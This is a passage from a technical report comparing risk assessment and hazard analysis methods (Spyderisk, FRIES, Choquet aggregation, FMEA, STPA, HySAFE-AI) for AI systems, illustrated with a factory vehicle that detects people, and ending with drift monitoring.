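Some failures involve several rows, so a manager who gives each row to a different specialist could miss them. Suppose an attacker breaks into the server that holds the training data and relabels everyone in an orange vest as a pallet. A security specialist would record a breach in which no personal data leaked, and a safety specialist who checked the brakes and cameras would find no fault. But the next version of the detector would learn to classify people in orange vests as pallets, and the vehicle might drive past them too fast.

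Privacy rules can affect fairness in a similar way. Suppose the factory has test recordings of 1,000 encounters, ten of them with wheelchair users, and the vehicle detected everyone. By the earlier calculation for trials without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the vehicle misses at most 0.3% of people on foot and 26% of wheelchair users. If a new privacy rule requires the factory to delete half the recordings at random, these bounds rise to 0.6% and 45%, so the team still has good evidence about people on foot but very little about wheelchair users.

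Measuring the difference requires recording who uses a wheelchair, which is sensitive information. *Benchmarking Trust* (Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2024) cites a general warning that fairness between groups may reduce privacy, because developers may have to reveal sensitive attributes to check for fairness.

### Spyderisk: a graph of assets and threats

Spyderisk, an open-source tool from the University of Southampton, traces such links automatically. Phillips, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Knowledge-Based Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe its five main ingredients, shown here with examples from the factory:

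| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | A thing, person or place in the system | The training data |
| Relation | A directed link between two assets | The detector learns from the training data |
| Threat | Something that could cause harm | Someone alters the labels |
| Consequence | What the threat does to an asset | The training data lose their integrity |
| Control | A measure that can make a threat less likely | Only two people can change the labels |

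The user draws a diagram of the system as it should work and states how bad it would be if the most important assets failed. The software takes the threats from a knowledge base, so the user does not list any. The researchers built up this knowledge base over more than ten years, and it contains 595 general threats to networked systems. Each threat has a matching pattern, a small arrangement of assets and relations that must be present for the threat to arise. The software adds the threat wherever its pattern fits the user's diagram. Before doing this, it uses other patterns to fill in details that users tend to forget, such as the network paths between computers.

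The software then calculates how one threat makes others more likely. Every asset has attributes that describe how far people can trust it, such as the integrity of data or a person's ability to notice a deception. A weak attribute makes certain threats more likely. The consequences of those threats weaken other attributes, which makes further threats more likely, and the software repeats the calculation until the results stop changing. It rates likelihood in levels such as Low and Medium, each about ten times as likely as the level below. A threat that needs several conditions at once gets the level of the least likely condition, and a consequence that several threats lead to gets the level of the most likely threat.

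These two rules play the same role as the AND and OR gates in a fault tree, but they lead to different errors. The rule for joint conditions avoids the over-optimistic multiplication in Chambers's protection layers, because two events cannot both happen more often than the rarer one does, whether or not they are independent. The rule for alternative causes can be too optimistic. Ten separate routes with a Low likelihood are together about as likely as one Medium route, but Spyderisk would still show Low. An earlier version of the approach used a Bayesian network, which the researchers dropped because it needed too many probabilities.

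Phillips and colleagues tested the tool on a 2014 attack in which intruders got into a German steel mill through a malicious email and took control of a furnace. The researchers drew 13 assets and 19 relations. In less than a minute, the tool added 104 assets and 667 relations and found 871 threats. The most likely route to the furnace matched the published account of the attack. When the researchers added a firewall rule between the office and plant networks, the likelihood of losing control of the furnace fell from Medium to Low, and the risk fell from High to Medium.

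This is good evidence that general patterns can reproduce a real attack, but weaker evidence that the tool would have predicted it, because the researchers knew the outcome when they drew the diagram and chose their assumptions. The published account also relies on a guess about how the intruders crossed from one network to the other.

### Patterns for machine learning

Senior and Taylor (2025), in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, added machine learning to the knowledge base. Their main example is a chain of four threats:

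1. The training data lose integrity, so the training algorithm becomes unreliable.
2. The algorithm produces wrong model parameters.
3. The wrong parameters make the model unreliable.
4. The model's predictions become inaccurate.

The researchers stored each threat separately, and the software links them into a chain because each threat's consequence is the cause of the next. Validating the model breaks this chain if it reveals that the parameters are wrong.

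The patterns so far cover the accuracy and fairness of predictions, including the effects of biased training data and users who tamper with a model's inputs. Senior and Taylor show that they could encode these threats, but they do not report a risk assessment of a working AI system. The research is part of THEMIS 5.0, a European project with pilots in healthcare, port operations and journalism. In 2026, Ruston McAleer and Borotis wrote that the project was still refining Spyderisk to give users clearer explanations.

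### From training data to detector to vehicle

For the factory vehicle, three assets are enough to show how the method works. The likelihoods in this table are invented:

| Asset | What could go wrong | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | An intruder reaches the server (Medium) and is able to change labels (High) | Medium |
| Detector | It learned from altered labels (Medium), or glare hides a person (Low) | Medium |
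| Vehicle | It acts on the detector's wrong output | Medium |

The intruder needs both access to the server and the ability to change labels, so the training data get the lower of the two levels. Either altered labels or glare can mislead the detector, so the detector gets the higher level. The detector's problem passes directly to the vehicle, so a weakness in computer security endangers people on the factory floor.

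If the factory restricts who can change labels and an intruder's chance of changing them drops to Low, the whole chain drops to Low. Further security work would not lower the vehicle's level, because the glare would remain. A safety laser scanner would help against both causes.

Validation is a less dependable control. If the test images are on the same server, the intruder may have relabelled those too, and the detector would score well by classifying orange vests as pallets. Phillips and colleagues rate most of the controls for networked systems as completely effective, but giving validation the same rating would hide this weakness.

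A control can also create new threats, and Spyderisk can represent them. Passwords, for example, keep intruders out but can be stolen or guessed. At the factory, a second server for test images would make validation more independent, but recordings of staff could leak from it too. Spyderisk would report that side effect only if somebody had stored a pattern for it. Likewise, however carefully the team models the factory, Spyderisk will not report that deleting recordings could worsen the detection of wheelchair users unless a pattern connects the two.

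Phillips and colleagues accept that their analysis is complete only "within the limits of the model". They argue that no risk assessment can cover more than its analysts know, and that users can quickly reanalyse an existing diagram after someone adds a new kind of threat. This is an advantage over a worksheet, where each team would have to think of the new threat for itself. However, somebody still has to notice the threat before it can be added.

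### FRIES: a single score for trust

Other researchers score each property and combine the scores. Rutinowski and colleagues adapted FMEA into the FRIES trust score, named after fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. The user picks one to three risks for each of these aspects from a fixed list, then scores each risk from 0 to 10 for occurrence, significance and detection. High scores are good here, so a 10 for occurrence means that the problem cannot happen. The formulas are:

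risk score = ∛(O × S × D)

aspect score = average of the aspect's risk scores

FRIES score = sum over the five aspects of (weight × aspect score)

The weights add up to 1. In the paper's example, two robustness risks score 6.60 and 5.19, which gives 5.89 for robustness. The total for all five aspects is 5.06. The cube root spreads the results more evenly. With random inputs, 45% of scores are 4.5 or lower, compared with 92% in ordinary FMEA.

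In this score, Rutinowski and colleagues use "safety" in an unusual sense, to mean protecting confidential data and models from unauthorised access. The score covers injuries only through one item on the list of risks, about wrong decisions with critical consequences, and users can choose other items instead.

Suppose a team does choose that item for the factory vehicle and gives it a 1 for occurrence, significance and detection. On the FRIES scales, these scores mean the problem is highly probable, extremely severe and unlikely to be noticed. If safety has a weight of 10% and the other four aspects each score 9, the total is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 out of 10.

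FRIES has a veto, but only for a score of 0. Rutinowski and colleagues write that a single 0 means nobody should trust the model as a whole, and the Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* explains that the total then becomes 0. But the algorithm printed in the paper sets only the affected aspect to 0, which would leave the vehicle with a total of 8.1. Under the stricter version, changing one score from 0 to 1 could raise the total from 0 to 8.2. The paper's text also includes the opposite rule, that a single 10 sets a whole aspect to 10. Taken literally, this rule would allow a team to cancel out a serious robustness risk by also listing one that cannot occur.

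Ten machine-learning researchers and users tried the score on three models and three datasets. One dataset, since retracted, consisted of videos of people on a university campus who did not know they were being recorded. Its total was 0 for some participants, which suggests that the software applied the stricter veto, but 5 for two others. For YOLO, an object detector of the kind a factory vehicle might use, the safety ratings covered nearly the whole scale. Participants also found it hard to tell a 4 from a 5.

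Rutinowski and colleagues call the score reliable because the other ratings agreed well enough, though they describe the trial as small. They introduced the fixed list of risks to make the ratings less subjective by helping users consider the same problems, but users still have to choose the weights. The list also doesn't deal with conflicts between aspects. For example, opening a model to inspection makes it easier to explain but makes confidential information harder to protect. The researchers leave open whether such demands can be reconciled.

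### Confiance.ai: combining unlike measurements

Confiance.ai, a French research programme, starts from decision theory. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, describe four steps. The team arranges the relevant attributes in a tree, finds a way to evaluate each one, converts the results to a common scale from 0 to 1, and combines them:

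u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ))

Here x₁ could be the vehicle's miss rate, and u₁ converts that rate into a degree of satisfaction, where 1 means complete satisfaction. F combines the converted values into a total, usually as a weighted sum.

A weighted sum can easily hide an unacceptable property. Take two vehicles with invented scores on the seven European requirements, all weighted equally:

| Vehicle | Robustness and safety | Each of the other six | Weighted sum | Lowest score |
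|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Vehicle A ranks first, although it is the one likely to hit somebody. The order reverses if robustness and safety together get more than about 19% of the weight, so the ranking depends on the chosen weights. Mattioli and colleagues say the weights should reflect the preferences of the people concerned. They mention taking the minimum score as another possible formula, which would rank B first whatever the weights, but they do not prescribe it or any veto.

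They are more concerned that a weighted sum treats the attributes as independent. If transparency and explainability are largely the same thing, a system that is good at explaining itself gets credit twice. They therefore suggest the Choquet integral, which gives an importance to every group of attributes as well as to each single one. Sebag (2022), in *NN-based Hierarchical Choquet Integrals*, gives the formula. With the scores sorted from lowest (a₁) to highest (aₙ), and a₀ = 0:

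total = sum over all i of μ(Aᵢ) × (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁)

Aᵢ is the group that remains after removing the attributes ranked below i, and μ is that group's importance, from 0 to 1. Suppose a vehicle scores 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for both transparency and explainability. With equal weights, the total is 0.7. If the team decides that transparency and explainability overlap, and that the pair deserves an importance of 0.4 instead of two thirds, the total is:

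1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.54

With the same formula, the team can cap the total at the safety score by giving an importance of 0 to every group of requirements that leaves out safety. But a full set of importances for the seven requirements consists of 126 numbers, and a factory would probably struggle to justify each of them.

Some of the attributes also have no agreed measure. Mattioli and colleagues concede that nobody can measure trustworthiness in the strict sense because, unlike length, it has no reference quantity to be compared with. But they say teams can still place each attribute on a scale and use rigorous procedures where human judgement is needed. For explainability, however, they say there are no unified methods or scales. Scores of 0.9 for explainability and 0.9 for accuracy therefore look comparable only because someone decided how to convert each attribute to a score.

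In 2023, the programme was still working on the last step. *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) later based it on a kind of arithmetic that replaces addition with taking the larger or smaller of two numbers. A total calculated with minimums can reflect the weakest attribute, which an average could hide.

### Measuring how much two properties overlap

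To correct for double counting, a team has to know how much the properties overlap. In *Representation of Trustworthiness Components in AI Systems*, Manziuk, Barmak and colleagues (2024) estimate this by breaking a concept's definition into its main elements and calculating what share of them also belongs to another concept. Their definition of transparency has four elements: explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. They count the first three as conveying information, which is also what explainability is about, so transparency overlaps with explainability by 75%. Privacy and freedom overlap by 55%, and the average across their 11 concepts is about 67%.

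These percentages depend heavily on wording. Manziuk and colleagues note that disclosure is also meant to convey information, and counting this purpose would raise the overlap from 75% to 100%. They acknowledge that the process is subjective, suggest involving several experts, and describe the results as indicative. The result may also change with the direction of the comparison, since explainability could lie entirely within transparency without covering all of it. The percentages also don't show whether two properties support each other or conflict. Privacy and transparency share some content, but publishing more about how the vehicle makes decisions could expose the people in its recordings.

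The same paper contains a much stricter way of combining properties. An AI system's action is acceptable only if it reaches a threshold for every concept, in every context considered:

acceptable actions = actions that pass concept 1 ∩ … ∩ actions that pass concept 11

This is a minimum rule, so good transparency cannot make up for poor safety. Double counting does not affect the result, because applying the same test twice does not change which systems pass. However, the rule allows no trade-offs. If the factory vehicle falls just short on explainability, it is rejected even if it is far safer than the forklift it would replace. Manziuk and colleagues do not test the rule on a real system, and someone would still have to set 11 thresholds.

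### A wider definition of risk for railways

Ladj and Boussif avoid a total score and propose widening the definition of risk. The risk assessment process in the railway standard EN 50126 originally focused on safety, but it also covers reliability, availability and maintainability because its definition of risk includes failures of those properties. Ladj and Boussif would extend that definition again, so that discrimination or a loss of privacy would go through the same process as a possible collision.

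They divide the analysis into four levels:

| Level | Railway example | Factory equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The railway company's management of AI | The manufacturer's rules for data and labelling |
| Application | Obstacle detection on a driverless train | The vehicle at work on the shop floor |
| Component | An object recognition system | Cameras, computer and detector |
| Model | A neural network | The trained detector alone |

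The team identifies risks at the application level, decides which are unacceptable, and turns the measures against them into requirements for the levels below. Safety may depend on robustness, reliability and explainability, while explainability may also support security and transparency. A change to the model can therefore affect several properties at once. For example, the wheeled robot's model became less precise when researchers made it more robust. A team that has mapped these dependencies would know to check safety again after such a change.

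In this framework, each risk has to meet an acceptance criterion, so a fair and transparent vehicle would still be unacceptable if it were too likely to injure someone. Ladj and Boussif leave the criteria for later work, though they think the railways' established principles for accepting safety risks could be adapted. They have not yet applied the framework to a real railway system. A factory that adopted the approach would have to decide, for example, how much more often its vehicle may fail to detect wheelchair users than people on foot before it has to stop running.

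## What side-by-side studies found

Few manufacturers have time to apply a dozen methods to one factory vehicle. To choose, they would want to know which methods find the most dangerous hazards when different teams analyse the same system. Researchers have made only a few such comparisons, mostly of FMEA and STPA, and the most detailed one covers a conventional car system.

### FMEA and STPA on a collision avoidance system

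In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) analysed a system that detects obstacles with radar and cameras, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They took its description from patents and published papers and treated it as ordinary hardware and software, so none of the entries in their analysis concerns a trained model.

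One researcher had already applied STPA to the system in an earlier study. A second researcher then applied FMEA to the same description without seeing the earlier results. Both worked for as long as they needed, and they estimated afterwards that they had spent about the same time. The STPA analyst went through 14 control commands and found 22 hazards, while the FMEA analyst found 21. The STPA analyst then matched the two lists and the FMEA analyst checked the result. Together they had found 30 different hazards:

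| Found with | Hazards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | The engine torque does not fall during automatic braking |
| STPA only | 11 | The car brakes when there is no need |
| FMEA only | 8 | An attacker's device poses as a sensor |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures, with 13 shared hazards and 9 found only with STPA. The counts differ because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries, so the 13 shared entries in the FMEA worksheet correspond to 11 in the STPA list.

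STPA's developers had argued that it finds more hazards involving software, people and interactions between components. Sulaman and colleagues tested this by sorting the hazards by type and found no major difference. Both methods found many software hazards. Two of the 11 hazards found only with STPA involved interactions between components, compared with none of the 8 found only with FMEA. Neither analyst found any human errors. The researchers suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but it does warn a driver and wait for a response. Neither list includes the hazard that a driver who has had many false alarms might ignore a real one.

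The methods differed more in the information they produced about each hazard. The STPA analyst described causes in more detail, especially delayed or missing signals. The FMEA analyst ranked the hazards, though not always sensibly. The attack on the sensors scored 5 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection on five-point scales. Its RPN was 15, the lowest in the worksheet and a score that Sulaman and colleagues call misleading. The adversarial attack in Chambers's worksheet came last for the same reason.

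They conclude that FMEA and STPA complemented each other, since neither found everything. That is plausible, but only one analyst used each method, so the study cannot show whether the lists differed because of the methods or the analysts. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had five years in research. Two people using the same method might have produced lists that differed just as much.

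The overlap also depends on how strictly someone matches the entries. The hazards found only with FMEA include "erroneous radar and camera", and those found only with STPA include incorrect input from the object detection system, with a malfunctioning camera or radar as a possible cause. These look like the same hazard, as do a failure to activate the automatic brake (FMEA) and a missing brake signal (STPA). Merging both pairs would raise the overlap from 11 of 30 hazards to 13 of 28.

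Earlier comparisons had favoured STPA more clearly. According to the review by Sulaman and colleagues, one team compared it with the fault trees used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft. The team concluded that STPA found every cause in the trees, plus others, including some in the software and system design. Another team used STPA on an air traffic procedure and identified 19 safety requirements missing from two official analyses. Nancy Leveson, who developed the theory behind STPA, co-authored both studies. People who know a method well and want it to succeed will probably apply it more thoroughly than an average team would, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

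### What practitioners thought of the two methods

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked whether people who work on AI would want to use FMEA or STPA. They interviewed 30 practitioners, from six companies, who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

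The participants liked the structure of both FMEA and STPA. Many already knew something like FMEA, but they noticed that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. STPA appealed to them because it starts from the people affected and what they value. Some worried that its control loops would misrepresent social relationships, and several wanted evidence that it worked before investing in it.

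Participants expected both methods to be hard to apply to the model itself. One research scientist said that a large model's functions are spread throughout it, so "the boundaries are not there anymore". Another participant doubted that anyone could score likelihood, because a future social harm might be 10% or 90% likely. A product manager also saw organisational obstacles, saying that companies would have to hire a new type of person and change what they reward engineers for.

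These interviews are evidence about whether teams would adopt the methods, but not about how many hazards the methods find, because no participant was an expert in safety engineering or carried out a full analysis. Rismani and colleagues also point out that either method might slightly improve the safety of a system that classifies people by gender, but that neither can settle whether anyone should build such a system, even with better training.

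### Both methods on an image generator

The same group then tried both methods on a product that turns text into pictures. For *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), they gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such models. They analysed three stages separately:

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
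|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the generator with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals depend on how much of each stage the analyst covered, so equal totals do not mean that the methods are equally good. In the first stage, the analyst applied STPA to four of the six control actions in the diagram, and in the last stage applied FMEA to three of the seven steps in the filmmaker's work. Covering the rest would have made both lists longer.

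Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the generator might work less well for artists from those groups. The researchers knew of no earlier discussion of this problem.

Only STPA revealed problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might send them to the product team too late for it to build the filters. In the FMEA, analysts followed the data from one filter to the next and checked whether each might remove too much, too little or the wrong data. For the factory vehicle, a similar FMEA might reveal that a filter for blurred images also removes most images of running workers, while an STPA might reveal that nobody told the labelling team about a new uniform.

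One researcher carried out all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and three co-authors commented on the results. Using one researcher avoids the main weakness of the collision avoidance study, where the analysts differed as well as the methods. However, once the researcher had thought of the new English words with one method, they were easy to find again with the other. PHASE, the guideline Rismani and colleagues published in 2024, builds on STPA alone, so it adds no comparison with FMEA.

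### HySAFE-AI: looking inside an end-to-end model

FMEA and fault trees are harder to apply when a single model does everything. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) examines end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, much like the "black box" in Chambers's vehicle. The researchers, all from the chip company Nvidia, combined parts of two published models into a reference design and analysed it on paper.

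They give three reasons why the classical methods fit such a model poorly. FMEA and FTA treat a part as either working or failed, but the numbers inside a model can be wrong by any amount. The methods also assume that an analyst can trace a failure to its cause, which is difficult when millions of parameters interact. Finally, the methods assume stable behaviour, but a model's behaviour depends on its surroundings and the sequence of earlier inputs.

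HySAFE-AI keeps both FMEA and fault trees but requires access to the model's architecture. The team examines the blocks inside the model, such as the one that compresses camera images and the one that plans a path, then links typical AI failures to the guide words of ordinary software FMEA. A hallucinated pedestrian, for example, counts as an "incorrect value". In the fault tree, several internal failures replace the single event "the model fails".

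The worksheet has eight rows. These four show the scores before and after the proposed safeguards:

| Failure | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compressed model reports imaginary obstacles | 9 | 7 | 4 → 1 | 252 → 63 |
| The model mispredicts how other road users will move | 9 | 7 | 4 → 1 | 252 → 63 |
| The training data lack new road users, such as e-scooters | 9 | 6 | 4 → 1 | 216 → 54 |
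| The planner chooses a physically impossible manoeuvre | 10 | 5 | 3 → 1 | 150 → 50 |

The first row shows why it can help to look inside the model. Developers often store a model's numbers with less precision, which is called quantisation, so that it will run on a smaller computer. This can make the model detect objects that aren't there or miss faint ones. A team whose worksheet has one row for "the model" might never ask about it. If the factory vehicle's manufacturer tested the full model and installed a quantised one, the test results would not apply to the vehicle in use.

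The lower RPNs are much less convincing. In all eight rows, the whole reduction comes from changing the detection score to 1, the best possible value. Pitale and colleagues base the original scores on expert judgement and report no test of how often the safeguards would detect these failures. If the safeguard in the first row improved detection only from 4 to 3, the RPN would be 189 instead of 63. Some remedies affect a different score. Training a model to cope with lower precision makes its errors rarer, which should lower the occurrence score, but doesn't make the remaining errors easier to notice.

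The new fault tree has a similar problem. The researchers add a monitor that estimates the model's uncertainty and a check that rejects physically impossible paths, so that a single failure inside the model is no longer enough to cause an accident. But a smooth swerve around an imaginary pedestrian is physically possible, so the path check would accept it. Only the monitor could prevent the swerve, and it might share the model's weaknesses if both learned from similar data.

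Pitale and colleagues argue that these models have no clear causal chains, yet they enter a cause in every row of their worksheet. The causes, such as too little training data, are reasonable hypotheses that a team could test by changing one factor at a time and retraining the model. The paper does not compare its worksheet with an ordinary FMEA of the same design, so it is unclear how many of the eight failures the ordinary method would have missed.

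### Why one review left out fault trees

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, selected ten techniques for assessing catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They found more than 100 techniques, mostly from an international standard and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and chose the ten by argument, without testing them.

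Fault trees were not among them. Koessler and Schuett think fault trees may be too simple on their own, because they reduce the sources of a risk to "binary events and linear causal chains". The objection to binary events is sound, as the earlier example of several small errors adding up to a collision showed. The objection to linear chains is less fair, since an AND gate can join causes from separate branches, but an ordinary fault tree cannot represent a loop. For example, if one company shortens its safety tests to keep up with a rival and the rival responds by doing the same, each company's decisions are both a cause and an effect of the other's.

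Koessler and Schuett rejected the fault tree but selected two closely related methods, the fishbone diagram and the bow tie diagram. A fishbone diagram traces a risk back to its causes and the causes behind them. A bow tie diagram puts the causes of an event on one side and its consequences on the other, with the controls that should prevent or limit the harm. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that fishbone diagrams can't represent feedback loops either, and they think variations of fault trees may be very useful. One such variation is the Bayesian network, which suits analysts who need estimates, as Touzet and colleagues do.

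Another of their criteria excluded many techniques for assessing hardware reliability, because hardware failures seemed much less important for catastrophic AI risks. They would reconsider this if AI became part of critical infrastructure. The criterion does not apply to the factory vehicle, whose brakes wear out and sensors break.

Koessler and Schuett include STPA in their selection but recommend it cautiously. They suggest starting with bow tie diagrams, which are quicker to learn, and using STPA for complex issues. They report its inventors' claim that it finds more causes than other methods, but add that it may find different causes rather than additional ones. The collision avoidance study fits that possibility better than the inventors' claim, because each analyst missed hazards that the other found.

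### How to validate a hazard analysis

Nobody has a complete list of the factory vehicle's hazards, so a team can't check a worksheet the way it can test a detector on images with known answers. Rismani and colleagues (2023) explain that validation is hard because analysts try to predict failures that have not yet happened. They compared their findings with published research. A match is some evidence that a hazard is real, but only for hazards that were already known. An entry without a match could be a newly discovered hazard or a mistake.

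The overlap between two independent lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

In the collision avoidance study, the STPA list had 22 hazards and the FMEA list had 19 after merging entries that matched the same STPA hazard. Eleven hazards were on both lists, so the estimated total is 22 × 19 / 11 = 38. The analysts found 30, so about 8 would still be missing. If the two further pairs are also merged, the estimated total is about 32, of which 4 would be missing.

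The formula assumes that each hazard is equally easy to find and that finding it with one method doesn't affect the chance of finding it with the other. Obvious hazards tend to be on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Methods that direct attention to different hazards make it too high. The result is too uncertain to use as a safety figure, but a small overlap is a good reason to ask a third person to look for hazards.

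Counting hazards also rewards long lists and gives trivial hazards the same weight as grave ones. Sulaman and colleagues define an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but they do not report how many entries were irrelevant. The image generator study counted a slow response as one failure mode, the same as a filter failure that could let users create sexual images of real people without their consent. Grouping hazards by severity before counting them would make the comparison fairer.

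A manufacturer can also check a worksheet against experience by keeping the original version unchanged and, after a year, counting how many of the vehicle's near misses had a matching row. If only 12 out of 20 did, the analysis was too narrow. Matching all 20 would be encouraging, but mostly about common hazards, because a hazard that leads to a death once in 50 years would probably not have appeared in that year.

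Sulaman and colleagues suggest repeating their comparison with two or more teams of three or four analysts, each team using one method. Several teams per method would be better, because the results would then show how much teams using the same method differ. The organisers could assign the teams at random, give them equal time, and have the lists judged by people who don't know which method produced them. To test the methods on an AI function, the organisers could use a detector with weaknesses that only they know about, such as a tendency to miss crouching workers. The main result would be whether a team's analysis led it to propose a test or safeguard that dealt with the weakness.

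### The methods compared

None of these studies can tell a manufacturer which method finds the most hazards in an AI function. It is easier to compare what the methods need and what they leave out. VDA's *TRS Yellow Volume* (2025), from the German car industry association, presents FMEA, FTA, HAZOP, STPA and other methods in a standard format. The table here concentrates on how each method deals with an AI output:

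| Method | Input | Assumption about the AI output | Relations captured | Gives a number? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Intended behaviour of each node | Someone can state what the right output is | One deviation, its causes and its consequences | No | Errors that nobody can recognise without a specification |
| CV-HAZOP | The path of information from scene to output | Lost information can make it wrong | Visual conditions and lost information | No | Mistakes in developing the model |
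| HILLS | The system, the development steps and the model's interior | Development mistakes can make it wrong | Deviations at three levels | Only made-up examples | Which feature inside the model is wrong |
| FMEA | Parts and their functions | A team can score how often it is wrong | One failure and its effects | RPN | Combinations of failures, and harm without a failure |
| ML FMEA | Development steps | A good process makes it reliable | Development defects and model weaknesses | Scores for each defect | How much a defect affects the model |
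| HySAFE-AI | The model's architecture | Teams can trace errors to blocks inside the model | Internal failures and driving behaviour | RPN | Whether the safeguards detect the errors |
| FTA | One unwanted event | It is either acceptable or a failure | Combinations of causes | Probability | Small errors that add up, and unlisted shared causes |
| LOPA | One initiating event and its safeguards | Its errors do not disable the safeguards | One route to an accident | Frequency | Safeguards that fail together |
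| Weighted conditions | Test results and how often each condition occurs | Its error rate is stable within a condition | Conditions and error rates | Probability | Conditions missing from the tests |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Labelled cases with measured conditions | It is equally reliable in similar situations | Current conditions and error rates | Upper bound on the error rate | Differences that no sensor measures |
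| Bayesian network | Causes and probability tables | Its errors depend on the listed causes | Causes that influence one another | Probability | Causes missing from the diagram |
| Expert risk models | Expert estimates and model capabilities | It can cause harm by succeeding as well as by failing | Steps from a capability to a harm | Probability or likelihood band | Mistakes that the experts share |
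| STPA, including PHASE | Losses and a control diagram | It can be unsafe in context even if nothing has failed | Commands and feedback | No | People outside the control loops |
| Search for affected people | Life-cycle phases and the people involved | It can cause harm while working as intended | Activities, people and nature | No | Which effects matter most |
| Human–machine interaction analysis | Points where one passes something to the other | People may misuse or ignore it | Actions of the person and the machine | No | How often each failure occurs |
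| Socio-technical alignment | Judgements about technology, people and organisation | Its risk depends on how well people can use it | The fit between all three | A multiplier with no agreed formula | Accidents that no operator could prevent |
| Spyderisk | A diagram of assets and their relations | It is only as trustworthy as the data and model behind it | Chains of threats | Likelihood and risk levels | Threats without a stored pattern |
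| Trust scores, such as FRIES | Ratings of each property | Its qualities fit on a common scale | Few or none in a simple weighted sum | One score | An unacceptable property hidden by good ones |
| Railway trustworthiness framework | Risks at the application level | It must be acceptable for every property | Properties and system levels | Not yet | Criteria that nobody has set |

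## When the analysis must be repeated, and what standards require

A finished worksheet describes the factory vehicle and its surroundings as they were when the team analysed them. Four kinds of change can make it wrong:

| Change | Example | Entries that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Staff swap their yellow vests for navy winter jackets | How often the detector misses someone |
| Retraining | Developers add images of crouching workers | Every test result for the old model |
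| New site | A second factory buys the vehicle but has no fences | Safeguards and operating conditions |
| Supplier's update | The supplier retrains the LiDAR-based system on recordings from the same shifts as the main AI's | The independence of the two systems |

A supplier's update is the easiest change to overlook because nobody at the factory made it. Schmitt and colleagues note that sensor firmware changes even while a model is in development, which makes earlier and later recordings inconsistent. A manufacturer can require suppliers to announce updates, and install them only after checking which worksheet entries they affect.

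Chambers lists periodic software updates among the existing safeguards against drift, and periodic retraining among the controls for the path planner. But an update that helps the detector with navy jackets may make it worse at something it used to do well, so a safeguard can also be a reason to repeat the analysis. He also recommends "adaptive control strategies" against drift. If these let the vehicle adjust its own behaviour continuously, there would be no obvious time to repeat the analysis.

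### Reviews by date and reviews by trigger

Companies usually repeat a risk analysis at fixed intervals or after a particular event, such as an accident. Chambers concludes that both approaches can miss some risks that change over time. He gives no worked example, but a simple one is a team that reviews the worksheet once a year. If the jackets arrive a week after the review, the entries will be wrong for almost a year.

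A trigger can fail because nobody measures the thing that changed, or because the change is too slow. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the vehicle's error rate rises by more than 5% from one week to the next. If the rate rises by 1% every week, the alarm never sounds, but after a year the rate is 1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68 times what it was. Comparing each week's rate with the original test results would catch this slow rise.

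Chambers still recommends moving from one-time assessments to reviews based on triggers and on the system's whole life cycle. He adds that engineers have not yet developed suitable methods for ongoing oversight and monitoring.

DNV (2026), a Norwegian assurance and risk management company, argues in *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that companies can adapt established risk management to AI, but that assuring a system once is not enough because AI does not behave as a fixed, predictable component. DNV recommends real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence and repeated evaluation of the risks. It has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells assurance, but Chambers reached much the same conclusion while working at a regulator.

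DNV also recommends linking each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, which would make it easier to repeat only part of an analysis. If the claim "the vehicle detects people in time" lists "staff wear yellow vests" as an assumption, a manager who orders navy jackets instead can see which claim to recheck.

### A monitoring loop for the factory vehicle

The numbers in this example are invented. The miss rate is hard to monitor directly because misses are rare and the vehicle's log does not record them. If the vehicle meets 1,000 people a week and misses 2.1 in 10,000, it will miss about one person every five weeks. The team would need many months to notice that the rate had doubled.

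The team therefore gives workers radio tags and counts late detections instead. The vehicle needs one metre to slow from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second, so it must start braking four metres from a person to be slow enough at three. A detection is late if the vehicle has not reported a tagged worker by the time the worker is five metres away. Most late detections are harmless, because the vehicle still has a metre in which to detect the worker before it must brake.

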